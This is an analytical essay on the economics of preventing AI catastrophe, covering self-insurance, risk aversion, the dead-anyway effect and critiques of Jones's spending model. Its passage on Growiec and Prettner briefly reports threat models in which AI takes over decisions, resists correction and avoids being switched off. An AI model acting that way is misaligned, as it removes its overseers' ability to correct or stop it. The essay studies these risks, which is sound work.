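Self-insurance against a rare catastrophe must yield a large benefit per dollar to be worthwhile, though the required benefit is smaller if the catastrophe is more severe. Stored food can meet a high requirement, since a few dollars of grain may be worth thousands to someone who would otherwise starve. Spare power stations that would stand idle for decades are harder to justify.

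In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) dispute the claim that the cost of self-insurance doesn't depend on the risk. They argue that preparing for a famine every seven years must cost more than preparing for one every 25 years, because the country has less time to fill its stores. They are right if famines arrive on schedule and food doesn't spoil. But an AI catastrophe has no schedule, and a country that each year stores a thirtieth of the food it needs will have only a thirtieth if the catastrophe comes after one year. It would have to fill the store now and replace food as it spoiled. If grain kept for ten years, the worldwide store would cost about $53 billion a year to renew.

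### The island with two agencies

Ihori and McGuire ask how a nation should choose between self-insurance and self-protection when it cannot buy insurance from anyone else. They imagine an island that floods every other year. The island can protect itself by building dikes. Dikes 6 feet high would reduce flooding to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet high to one in 11. It can also self-insure by storing goods in dry years to use in wet ones.

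The stores become cheaper as floods become rarer. To have 10 units ready for the next flood, the island must set aside 10 units each dry year if it floods every other year, but only 2 if it floods every sixth. Dikes therefore also reduce the cost of the stores, which is easy to overlook because the saving appears in the warehouse budget.

Suppose the island earns 100 a year, a flood destroys 50, and the 6-foot dikes cost 5 a year. With full stores, the islanders can consume 75 every year without dikes and about 86.7 with them. But if one agency runs the dikes and another runs the stores, the dike agency sees no benefit from preventing floods, because the stores already equalize consumption between wet and dry years. It doesn't build the dikes, and the islanders end up with 75. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard, since the nation takes excessive risk and bears the cost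 itself. The dike agency would build the dikes if it counted the savings on stores.

Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments pay too little attention to making disasters less likely. The abstract of the journal version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, blames "myopic bureaucracies". Both versions are theoretical, and the result is most extreme when stores replace the whole loss at a constant price. But Ihori and McGuire think that stockpiling has diminishing returns. In one of their examples, setting aside 1 unit yields 1 in the flood, but setting aside 8 yields only 4. They maintain that dikes would still be neglected, but with diminishing returns a nation would usually stop short of full cover, and the remaining gap would give even a short-sighted dike agency some reason to act.

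Self-insurance would leave much of the loss from an AI catastrophe uncovered, because no stockpile replaces the dead. An AI regulator is therefore unlikely to abandon prevention because the health ministry has bought masks. It is easier to imagine a regulator overlooking how much money safer AI would save everyone else on their own preparations.

The problem worsens when nations benefit from each other's spending. Under the usual assumption that people worry less about a given loss as they grow richer, a country spends less on its own security when an ally's spending makes it better off. The ally may then have to spend more, until one country provides all of some measure and the others ride free. Ihori and McGuire suggest that in the alliance between the United States and Japan, the United States mainly supplies protection, by deterring attack, while Japan mainly supplies insurance, by limiting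 the damage. Both gain from this division, but total spending is still too low. Countries can free-ride in the same way on refuges and vaccines that could save people everywhere, while food stores mostly serve whoever owns them. A country without its own AI developers may also have little influence over prevention, which leaves stockpiling as the part it can control.

### When preparation encourages risk

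Good preparation can tempt people to take larger risks. This is partly sensible, because self-insurance and self-protection are substitutes. For example, a country with better hospitals should spend a little less on avoiding illness. It becomes a problem when one party prepares and another takes the risk. AI developers do not pay for public food stores, but they might cite them as a reason to release a dangerous system. Executives with places in a private refuge would also have less to lose personally.

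In the three-layer example, the layers have a 10%, 20% and 5% chance of failing. Suppose new refuges halve the chance that resilience fails, and developers respond by raising the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 12%. The risk of extinction still falls, from 0.1% to 0.06%, but the risk of a survivable global catastrophe rises from 1.9% to about 2.3%. Developers would have to double the chance of a catastrophe to cancel the whole reduction in extinction risk, and the risk of a survivable global catastrophe would then be 3.9%.

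A charge equal to the expected harm, like the one Trout proposes, would limit this problem. Preparation would lower the charge only by as much as it lowered the expected harm, and developers who took more risk would pay more.

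## Self-protection when no insurance exists

People who cannot insure against an AI catastrophe, and cannot store enough to make up for it, can still try to make it less likely. When the loss is money, the most risk-averse people do not always spend the most on prevention, because if the loss happens anyway, they have also lost what they spent. This reason does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to be worse off from the spending.

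### Why a cautious person may spend less

In the first section's model, the best amount c to spend on prevention balances the fall in the probability of loss, times the utility gap between the two states, against the cost of being poorer in both:

−p′(c)·[U(W − c) − U(W − c − L)] = (1 − p)·U′(W − c) + p·U′(W − c − L).

Dividing both sides by U′(W − c), the value of an extra unit of money in the good state, makes this easier to read:

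−p′(c)·G = 1 − p + p·M.

G is the utility gap between the good and bad states, measured in good-state money. M is the value of an extra unit of money in the bad state divided by its value in the good state. For a risk-neutral person, G equals the loss L and M equals 1, so they spend on self-protection until the last unit spent cuts the expected loss by one unit.

Risk aversion raises both G and M, because a cautious person gains more from avoiding the loss but also minds more about being one unit poorer if the loss happens. The table compares three people who, after paying for prevention, would have 100 in the good state and 50 in the bad one. The last two columns give the smallest fall in the probability of loss, in percentage points, that would justify the last unit spent. The most cautious person has utility of −1/W².

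| Person | G | M | Fall needed if p is 10% | Fall needed if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 50 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Logarithmic utility | 69 | 2 | 1.59 | 2.16 |
| More cautious still | 150 | 8 | 1.13 | 3.00 |

When the loss is fairly unlikely, the most cautious person accepts a smaller reduction in risk for their money than others do, and so spends the most on prevention. At even odds, the most cautious person spends the least, because they expect to need the money badly half the time and want a much larger reduction in risk before giving it up.

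Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, proved that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily on self-protection. Self-insurance moves wealth towards the bad state, whereas spending on self-protection reduces wealth in both the good and the bad state. Peter reports a more discouraging result from Sweeney and Beard. For any two people in the expected-utility model, there is some kind of self-protection on which the first would spend more and another on which the second would.

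### Prudence and probability thresholds

In one of Peter's examples, someone with wealth of 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to cut the chance to 35%. Without prevention, they have a 65% chance of ending with 100 and a 35% chance of keeping 200. With prevention, they have a 65% chance of ending with 170 and a 35% chance of ending with 70. Average wealth is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same because the two outcomes are 100 apart with 65–35 odds in both cases. A person with logarithmic utility would pay at most about 27 for this reduction, so they would refuse to pay 30. The same person would pay nearly 36 to cut the risk from 35% to 5%, which reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

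Economists call people prudent if they would rather face an unavoidable extra gamble when they are well off than when they are badly off. (Mathematically, the third derivative of U is positive, as it is for both cautious people in the table.) Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, illustrate this with two lotteries from a 1970 paper by Mao. The first pays 1 with a probability of three-quarters and 3 otherwise. The second pays 2 with a probability of three-quarters and 0 otherwise. Moving from the first to the second is like paying one unit for self-protection, since it raises the chance of the better prize but lowers both prizes by one. Mao offered the choice to professional risk managers, who mostly disliked the second lottery. Gollier and colleagues compare self-protection to buying a raffle ticket, which costs money for certain and only improves the odds. This comparison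 makes it less surprising that a prudent person might decline self-protection.

Later researchers looked for the conditions under which more cautious people do spend more on prevention, and most of their answers involve a threshold probability. Jullien and colleagues showed in 1999 that greater risk aversion raises spending only if the less cautious person's chance of loss, when they spend the amount that is best for them, is below a threshold. The threshold depends on which people are being compared. In the table, it is about 39% for the risk-neutral person and the one with logarithmic utility, and about 24% for the two cautious people. The result is hard to apply because an outsider would need to know both people's preferences to find the threshold.

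With two outcomes, the variance of wealth is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a loss, and is largest at p = 0.5. Lowering a probability that is already below one-half therefore reduces the variance, while lowering a probability from 90% to 80% increases it. Eeckhoudt and Gollier showed in 2005 that if a risk-neutral person would choose spending that leaves the risk at one-half, every prudent person would spend less than that. Below one-half, risk aversion tends to raise spending, while prudence tends to lower it.

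Whether an AI catastrophe falls below such a threshold depends on the period considered. Peter notes that American homes have about a 1% chance of burglary each year, which becomes 14% over the 15 years that a typical alarm lasts. A catastrophe with a 5% chance each year would have a 54% chance of happening within 15 years. People who doubt that prevention will work, and who expect to be poor and need their savings if it fails, may then have a coherent reason to keep their money rather than spend it on prevention.

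Experiments give the theory some support. Peter lists several in which prudent people spent less on self-protection. The evidence on risk aversion is weaker. Two laboratory studies and one on flu vaccination found that it had no effect, while another experiment found that risk-averse people spent more, particularly when the probability of loss was below one-half. Peter considers the lack of empirical work the biggest weakness in this literature, and there is hardly any evidence from outside the laboratory.

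The theory above also assumes that people know the probabilities, which nobody does for AI. Aversion to unknown probabilities can raise or lower spending on prevention. It raises spending in a 2011 model by Snow, because prevention in that model also reduces uncertainty about the risk. Alary and colleagues do not make that assumption and find conditions under which the aversion lowers spending. Safety research that reveals how dangerous a system is would fit Snow's model better than a precaution whose effect nobody can measure.

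### Paying before the loss

The models so far treat the spending and the loss as simultaneous. But people usually pay for an alarm or a safety test well before the danger it guards against. Menegatti put this into a two-period model in 2009. The person has wealth W₁ now and W₂ later, spends c now, and may lose L later. The condition becomes

−p′(c)·[U(W₂) − U(W₂ − L)] = U′(W₁ − c).

The right side no longer contains the bad state, because the person pays while still unharmed. If they have 100 now, after paying, and 100 later without the loss, the right side of the shorter formula is 1. The three people in the table then need the probability to fall by 2.00, 1.44 and 0.67 percentage points, whatever the value of p. In this case, the more cautious person always spends more. Menegatti's assumptions were slightly different, but he also found that risk aversion and prudence can both raise spending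 if the probability is no more than one-half.

This result depends on people being unable to save. Saving is a more flexible way to prepare for a loss of money, and it uses the same income as prevention. A prudent person saves more when the future is risky. The extra saving makes each unit spent on prevention more painful now and narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes later. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter find that when people can choose how much to save, those with more sharply curved utility always buy more self-insurance but buy more self-protection only if the loss is unlikely enough. When people cannot save, those with more sharply curved utility spend more on both only if they have enough to live on now.

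That last condition matters because, in a two-period model, the curvature of the utility function determines both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike being poorer in one year than in the next. Gollier and colleagues point out that "more risk averse" therefore has no clear meaning here. Someone who expects to be much richer later may refuse to pay for prevention now because they have little money to spare, whatever they think about risk.

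Savings could reduce the harm from a survivable catastrophe if the assets kept some value, so saving is an alternative to prevention. Savings are useless after extinction, so a prudent person who fears it has no reason to build a reserve against it and would, if anything, save less, as explained in the earlier discussion of interest rates.

### Prevention when the loss is extinction

Suppose that money is worthless after extinction, as the section on extinction cover argued, and write D for the utility of being dead. It does not depend on wealth, so it does not depend on c either. Expected utility is

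(1 − p(c))·U(W − c) + p(c)·D.

One more unit of spending brings a gain of −p′(c)·[U(W − c) − D], and costs U′(W − c) only if the person survives. Dividing by U′(W − c) again gives

−p′(c)·V = 1 − p, where V = [U(W − c) − D]/U′(W − c).

V is the money value of being alive rather than dead, measured by what money is worth to a living person. The formula is the earlier one with V in place of G and with M equal to zero, because no one is alive in the bad state to be affected by having less money.

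The closest ordinary case is a lawyer who charges a fee only after winning. Peter describes a model of this kind by Liu and colleagues, in which the client pays c in the good state and nothing in the bad one:

(1 − p(c))·U(W − c) + p(c)·U(W − L).

The condition has the same form, with 1 − p alone on the right side. If the three people in the table paid for prevention only in the good state, so that the bad state always left them with 50, they would need the probability to fall by 1.00, 0.72 and 0.33 percentage points at even odds. The most cautious person now needs the smallest fall, but needed the largest when people paid in both states. Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal in contests, where the effect of risk aversion on effort changes direction if only the winners pay.

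The two cases differ in one way. The contract lets the lawyer's client keep the money after losing, whereas people who pay to prevent extinction get nothing back if prevention fails. But they would then be dead, so losing the money would have no consequences for them. The usual reason for a cautious person to refuse, that they might be left with both the loss and the bill, therefore does not apply.

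High odds of failure are then no longer a reason to do nothing. In the first section, an uninsured person refused a device that cut the chance of a financial loss from 90% to 85%. If the loss were extinction, the same device would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 15%, and money not spent on it would almost certainly be useless.

Many catastrophes lie between these cases, killing some people and impoverishing others. M is then the chance that a given person survives, times the value of an extra unit to them if they do. With logarithmic utility, a catastrophe that kills nobody and halves everyone's wealth has an M of 2. If it also kills 90% of people, M falls to 0.2, because each person has only a 10% chance of surviving to use the money. At even odds, the right side of the condition is 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Cautious people therefore have less reason to hold back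 on self-protection when the catastrophe is deadlier, even before counting the greater harm it would do.

### If the money is spent before the danger arrives

The condition for extinction counts the cost only if people survive. That is right if they would have spent the money after the danger had passed, but most spending on AI safety happens earlier. If people pay out of what they would have consumed now, all of them feel the cost, and the condition becomes

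−p′(c)·[U(W₂) − D] = U′(W₁ − c).

When people are equally well off in both periods, this reduces to −p′(c)·V = 1. With 1 on the right-hand side instead of 1 − p, the risk reduction from the last unit spent has to be 1% larger if p is 1%, 11% larger if p is 10%, and twice as large if p is 50%.

The factor of 1 − p can return if people pay by saving less. Someone who takes the danger seriously saves only until a unit spent now is worth as much as the R units it would grow into, allowing for the chance of not living to spend them:

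U′(C₁) = (1 − p)·R·U′(C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are consumption in the two periods. Replacing the cost of spending now with the right side of this equation gives −p′(c)·V = (1 − p)·R, with V measured in the later period. If R is 1, this is the original condition.

But if everybody tried to save less, interest rates would rise. In Barro's model, described earlier, they rise by about as much as the risk of extinction. R is then roughly 1/(1 − p), which cancels the factor, so the right side is 1 again. The answer for the world as a whole depends on whether money for prevention comes from consumption or from investment, such as building factories, whose benefits would arrive only if humanity survived. At a 10% risk, funding prevention entirely from one or entirely from the other changes the answer by only about a tenth. The uncertainty about V and about the effect of spending on the risk is far larger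 than this difference.

### The dead-anyway effect

People can also ask how much a small cut in risk is worth to them. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which they trade money for such cuts. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of one in 10,000 has a value of $10 million. If money is worthless to the dead, the condition for extinction implies that this value is

V/(1 − p).

It equals V for someone in no danger and rises with the danger. It is 11% higher at p = 0.1, twice as high at p = 0.5 and ten times as high at p = 0.9. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the dead-anyway effect. A person who will probably die gives up little by spending their money, so someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

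Russian roulette illustrates the effect. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to remove one of four bullets. A rational person without heirs would do the opposite. Removing the only bullet raises the chance of survival from five in six to certainty, so it is worth giving up a sixth of the utility of being alive. Removing one of four raises it from two in six to three in six, which is worth giving up a third.

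A "high-payment" effect can work against this one. Each payment leaves people poorer, so the next one hurts more. Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that a community living near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, while a typical person facing the whole 10% risk alone would hardly pay that much. This effect matters less for extinction, because billions of people can share the cost.

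For ordinary deaths, the dead-anyway effect can reverse when people care about their heirs, as Breyer and Felder (2005) show in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*. If a parent's wages would stop at death and the family could not buy enough life insurance, money would be worth more after the parent's death than before it. A higher risk of death then makes the parent less willing to spend on safety, because the family may need the savings. The evidence is inconclusive. In a 1987 survey, most respondents offered more for a reduction in risk when the initial risk was smaller, which is the opposite of the dead-anyway effect.

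None of these complications applies to extinction, which leaves no heirs. People also cannot buy an annuity that pays more if humanity survives, as explained earlier. Breyer and Felder's simplest case, with no insurance and no bequests, seemed the least realistic for an individual's death but describes extinction well. Surveys about ordinary deaths are a poor test of this case, since the respondents probably had families in mind.

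Pratt and Zeckhauser do not think governments should normally spend according to the dead-anyway effect. Money is nearly worthless to a dying patient, but a public hospital spends taxpayers' money, and most taxpayers are healthy. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before knowing who would be in danger. If everyone had the same wealth, they would want each dollar to buy the same reduction in risk wherever the government spent it, so the government would not pay more for the same reduction when a patient was close to death.

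This correction does not remove the factor for extinction. The rule that Pratt and Zeckhauser derive weighs the utility of being alive against the expected value of money to those who pay, which is

p·U′(dead) + (1 − p)·U′(alive).

Everybody faces the same chance of extinction, so no group of taxpayers has money that is worth more because the group is safer. If money is worth nothing to the dead (U′(dead) = 0), the rule is exactly −p′(c)·V = 1 − p. Spending extra on a doomed patient is a distortion because someone else pays. That distortion doesn't arise when the world taxes itself to avoid extinction, because it is spending its own money.

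### Risk aversion and the value of life

Since M is zero, risk aversion can affect spending against extinction only through V. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) found it puzzling that people often assume those who are more risk averse must value their lives more. Risk aversion in the technical sense is a dislike of gambles that are more spread out, but the risk of dying is a gamble between two fixed outcomes, which can't be spread any further.

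Whether risk aversion raises V depends on what else is true of the people compared. It does if they don't care what happens to their money after death and being alive with nothing is exactly as bad as being dead. For example, someone with wealth of 100 has a V of 100 if their utility is proportional to wealth, and 200 if it is the square root of wealth. Gollier and colleagues explain that, under these assumptions, V is the same as "fear of ruin", a measure of how much a person would pay to reduce slightly the chance of losing everything.

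The connection breaks down if poverty can be worse than death for some people. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt show that a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse one can then have the same V, but that the risk-averse one would pay less to remove a danger entirely. Suppose the three people in the earlier table have wealth of 100 and a V of 900. To remove a 10% chance of death, the risk-neutral person would pay 90, the person with logarithmic utility 59, and the most cautious one 40. All three would pay the same for a tiny reduction, but a large payment would leave them poor, and the cautious people mind that more.

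The published version, *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk*, therefore concludes that the relationship is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions. This is less of a problem for the condition on extinction, because economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from what people accept to take small risks or pay to avoid them, and that estimate already includes any effect of risk aversion. Risk aversion matters again when spending is large enough to change how people live, because V falls as they become poorer. Multiplying V by a large reduction in risk will then overstate what they would pay.

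### Valuing protection that covers everyone

A safeguard against extinction protects everybody at once, so a government needs to know what it is worth to all of them together. Cook and Graham extended their model of irreplaceable things to this question. They argue that the benefit of public protection is the sum of what it is worth to each person, and that this sum depends on whether people can also buy insurance.

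The economist Richard Zeckhauser gives the example of a community that has one fire a year, which destroys $10,000 of property. Without insurance, its members may sensibly rent a fire engine for $12,000 a year, because it also spares each of them the risk of being the one whose house burns. If they could pool their losses, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. A lack of insurance can therefore make protection more valuable.

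Cook and Graham define the pure benefit of protection as its value when people can move money between states on fair terms. With W₁ and U₁ for wealth and utility if the person keeps the irreplaceable thing, and W₀ and U₀ if they lose it, each unit of reduced probability is worth

W₀ − W₁ + [U₁(W₁) − U₀(W₀)]/U₁′(W₁).

The last term is the utility gap expressed in money, like V. The first part corrects for the fact that protection changes the terms on which people insure or bet. In one of their examples, with utility proportional to wealth, the correction cancels the whole benefit. A person in this example has wealth of 100, a 10% chance of dying and no use for money after death. On fair terms they could have 111 if they live, giving an expected utility of 0.9 × 111, or 100. Removing the risk would be no better, since it would leave them with 100 for certain.

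No one can make such a bet on extinction, because claims that pay out only if humanity goes extinct have a price of zero. The same person has 100 if humanity survives and an expected utility of 90, so they would pay up to 10 to remove the risk. The correction no longer applies, because it depended on a market for these bets.

Cook and Graham also show that, for most irreplaceable things, the value per unit of probability lies between the ransom a person would pay to keep the thing and the compensation they would need for losing it. For a brooch, the two amounts could be close. For extinction, the best plan on fair terms leaves no wealth in the lost state, so the ransom at that level of wealth is zero, and no compensation is large enough. The value could therefore lie anywhere between zero and infinity, and only an estimate of V itself can narrow that range.

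Adding up the benefits changes the condition for a whole population. If N people each value life at V, and c is now their total spending, they should carry on until

−p′(c)·N·V = 1 − p.

Someone acting alone counts only their own V, so they stop spending when the last dollar still cuts risk by N times as much as it would at the level of spending that is best for all N people. Even someone who is terrified of extinction, and to whom the theory gives no reason to refuse, will therefore spend far too little unless a government or some other arrangement makes everybody pay together.

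## Estimates of what prevention is worth

The best amount for a government to spend on preventing extinction depends on the value of a life, the probability of extinction, and how much another dollar lowers that probability. Agencies already use a figure for the value of a life, and experts guess at the probability of extinction, but nobody has measured how much more spending would lower it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assigns numbers to all three and concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year under most of the assumptions he tries.

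### From Covid to $100,000 a person

Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic by staying at home and closing businesses. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, written when the expected death rate was 0.44%, he found that society would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

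The comparison is only suggestive, and Jones says he doesn't want to dwell on it. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths the lost output prevented. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that Covid deaths and the cost of avoiding them were fairly easy to identify, whereas it is unclear what spending on AI risk would achieve. He also suggests a comparison with climate change. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, though its trends are more predictable.

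The stronger argument uses American agencies' figure of about $10 million for the value of a statistical life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000, which is more than GDP per person, about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's income because it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones says, people might reasonably pay 5% to 10% of their income each year to remove it entirely. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth only a tenth as much.

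### How Jones's model works

In the model, people give up some consumption for a decade to make a one-time danger at the end of that decade less likely. They care only about their own remaining lives, not about future generations. Jones values each person's remaining life at 180 years of average consumption.

Let s be the share of GDP that people spend on safety each year for T years, and p₀ the risk if they spend nothing. Jones's equation for the remaining risk can be written as

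p(s) = p₀·[(1 − φ) + φ·(1 − ξ)^(T·s)].

Here φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. T·s is total spending in years of GDP. In Jones's baseline, p₀ is 1%, T is ten years, and φ and ξ are both one-half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%, but no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

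Under Jones's baseline assumptions, optimal spending on prevention is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how that figure changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
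| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as much as the living | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend doesn't always rise with the effectiveness of spending, ξ. It more than doubles as ξ rises from 20% to 50%, because each dollar achieves more. At 80% it falls, because a smaller budget removes most of the risk that can be removed.

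With the other parameters at their baseline values, the equation puts the best amount of spending at zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, if less than about 12% of the risk is removable, or if the initial risk is below about 0.24%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and ξ from 0 to 99%, with all values in each range equally likely. The value of life and the length of the dangerous period also varied. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. These results depend on the ranges he chose. In particular, he centred the range for ξ on one-half, which amounts to assuming that spending usually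 reduces the risk quite well.

### The break-even test

A simpler calculation finds how much a programme would have to reduce risk to justify its cost, without assuming how effective the spending would be. A programme costing 1% of American GDP for one year costs $850 per person. At $10 million per life saved, it is worth its cost if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 850 in 10 million, or 0.0085 percentage points. A ten-year programme at the same annual cost would have to lower the risk by about 0.085 percentage points.

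Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the risk.

| Risk over the decade | Share of it that the ten-year programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | Impossible, since removing all of it would not be enough |
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.85% |

Jones's baseline fails this test. In his equation, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years lowers the risk by about 0.034 percentage points, less than half of the reduction the programme needs to pass. His recommended 15.8% does worse, because it would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Even eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth only $50,000.

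The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. His August 2025 slides use the same equations. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the best level of spending at the baseline is zero, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

The model still supports heavy spending if the danger is much greater than 1%. Dividing the benefit by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so with the cost corrected, the 8.3% that Jones finds for a risk of 0.5% applies to a risk of 5%, and his baseline answer of 15.8% applies to a risk of 10%. A 5% risk is the median answer to one question in the expert survey he cites. A rough recalculation suggests that some spending would be worthwhile in about 15% of the simulations, instead of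 two-thirds, and in about half if the risk could be as high as 10%.

Jones's quickest calculation has the same problem. He assumes that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 years of consumption gives 1.8%, which he takes as the share of GDP to spend. The 1.8% is better read as a share of one year's consumption to be spent over the whole decade. That is 0.18% a year, or around $55 billion. This is still a very large budget for AI safety, but the full model gives zero with the same value of life and the same risk.

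The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about small budgets. The quick calculation assumes that the first dollars are extremely productive. The full model assumes that the hundredth billion is almost as productive as the first, although a sensible programme would presumably fund its best ideas first. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth at today's level of spending, so the model is a poor guide to whether the next billion dollars is worth spending.

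### A cheaper programme and a bigger question

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assess a particular set of measures and don't estimate the best total spending. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, counting only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) combine to a risk of about 1.85% per decade. At that risk, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

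The measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of that would go on defences against pandemics, such as protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley judge that the measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the American lives saved would be worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and with a higher value of life and a lower discount rate they find benefits over 20 times the cost.

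Their programme would break even at about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious assumptions. The AI part alone, at $10 billion, would need only 0.0015 points, or about 1.5 in 100,000. This is a much easier test than Jones's programme faces, because the cost is so much lower. The assumed reduction of 0.1 points is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds consistent with present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They don't divide that benefit among the three dangers, so a reader who trusts the pandemic measures but doubts AI research can't tell how much of the benefit would remain.

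There is also a firmer argument for spending on pandemic prevention. Pandemics as bad as Covid seem to happen about once a century, and preventing a fifth of them would cover the cost, whatever anyone believes about worse ones. AI has no comparable record of disasters to support such an argument.

Neither Jones's baseline nor this calculation depends on the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley think this is essential in a democracy, because someone who gave unborn people overwhelming weight would accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would not. Shulman and Thornley would fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges, only with whatever extra money voters are willing to give.

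Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a broader question: how much extinction risk should humanity accept in return for the wealth that advanced AI might bring? They split the probability of doom into steps. AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁, and takes over major decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human survival from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still resist correction when circumstances change, with probability p₄. The total is

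p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄.

If all four are one-half, the result is 19%. Someone who thinks takeover is much less likely and misalignment much more likely could get the same total but would want to spend money on different things.

Growiec and Prettner then compare the welfare of a world that develops such AI with one that continues to grow at 1.75% a year. The result depends mostly on whether utility has a ceiling, like the one that led some people to refuse any payment for a risk of death. If it does, which they think is the realistic case, growth can't make up for much risk of extinction, and a planner acting for humanity would sometimes choose not to develop the AI. If utility can rise without limit, a rich enough future can outweigh a substantial risk, but the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

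They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But they calculate what a planner would pay to eliminate the risk, and do not model how much of that risk research spending would remove.

### Guesses about risk

The probabilities of AI doom that Growiec and Prettner collect range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. At LeCun's figure, the ten-year programme in the break-even test would not pay for itself even if it worked perfectly, while at Yudkowsky's it would need to remove less than a thousandth of the danger to do so. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, estimate 0.38%. Most of these figures cover a period much longer than a decade, so the risk that a ten-year programme could affect may be smaller.

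Surveys don't settle the disagreement. Lashkari lists several reasons why experts might misjudge small probabilities, including how the questions are framed, and quotes a critic who accuses the organisers of the best-known survey of "a well-funded panic campaign". Shulman and Thornley accept that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. Forecasts on websites such as Metaculus have the same weakness as the bets on extinction discussed earlier.

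Part of the objection in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Growiec and Prettner do argue for this step. They say an AI needn't be hostile to compete with people for a limited supply of energy, and that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

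In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), Jones replies that even a 1% chance of doom, not just a 90% chance, justifies "economically large and meaningful" action. That is right if the action would remove the whole risk. But with his cost error corrected, spending 1% of GDP for a decade against a 1% risk is justified only if it removes at least about a twelfth of the danger, so his argument still depends on how effective the spending would be.

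Three other considerations would raise the estimates. Lashkari considers planning for the worst plausible probability when nobody knows the true one, which usually favours more spending. He also lists catastrophes that the value of life doesn't measure, such as mass unemployment or a few people seizing power. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity might reasonably fear extinction more than each person fears death, because families ordinarily live on through their children, which extinction would prevent.

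### Whether the money can buy safety

In his slides, Jones calls the case for spending "incomplete so far" and asks how effective mitigation is. He then assigns ξ a value without evidence. Measuring it would be hard even with a good research programme, because a catastrophe that didn't happen looks the same whether research prevented it or it was never likely. Researchers can show that a technique makes a model lie less often in a test, but they would still have to guess how much that changes the probability of extinction.

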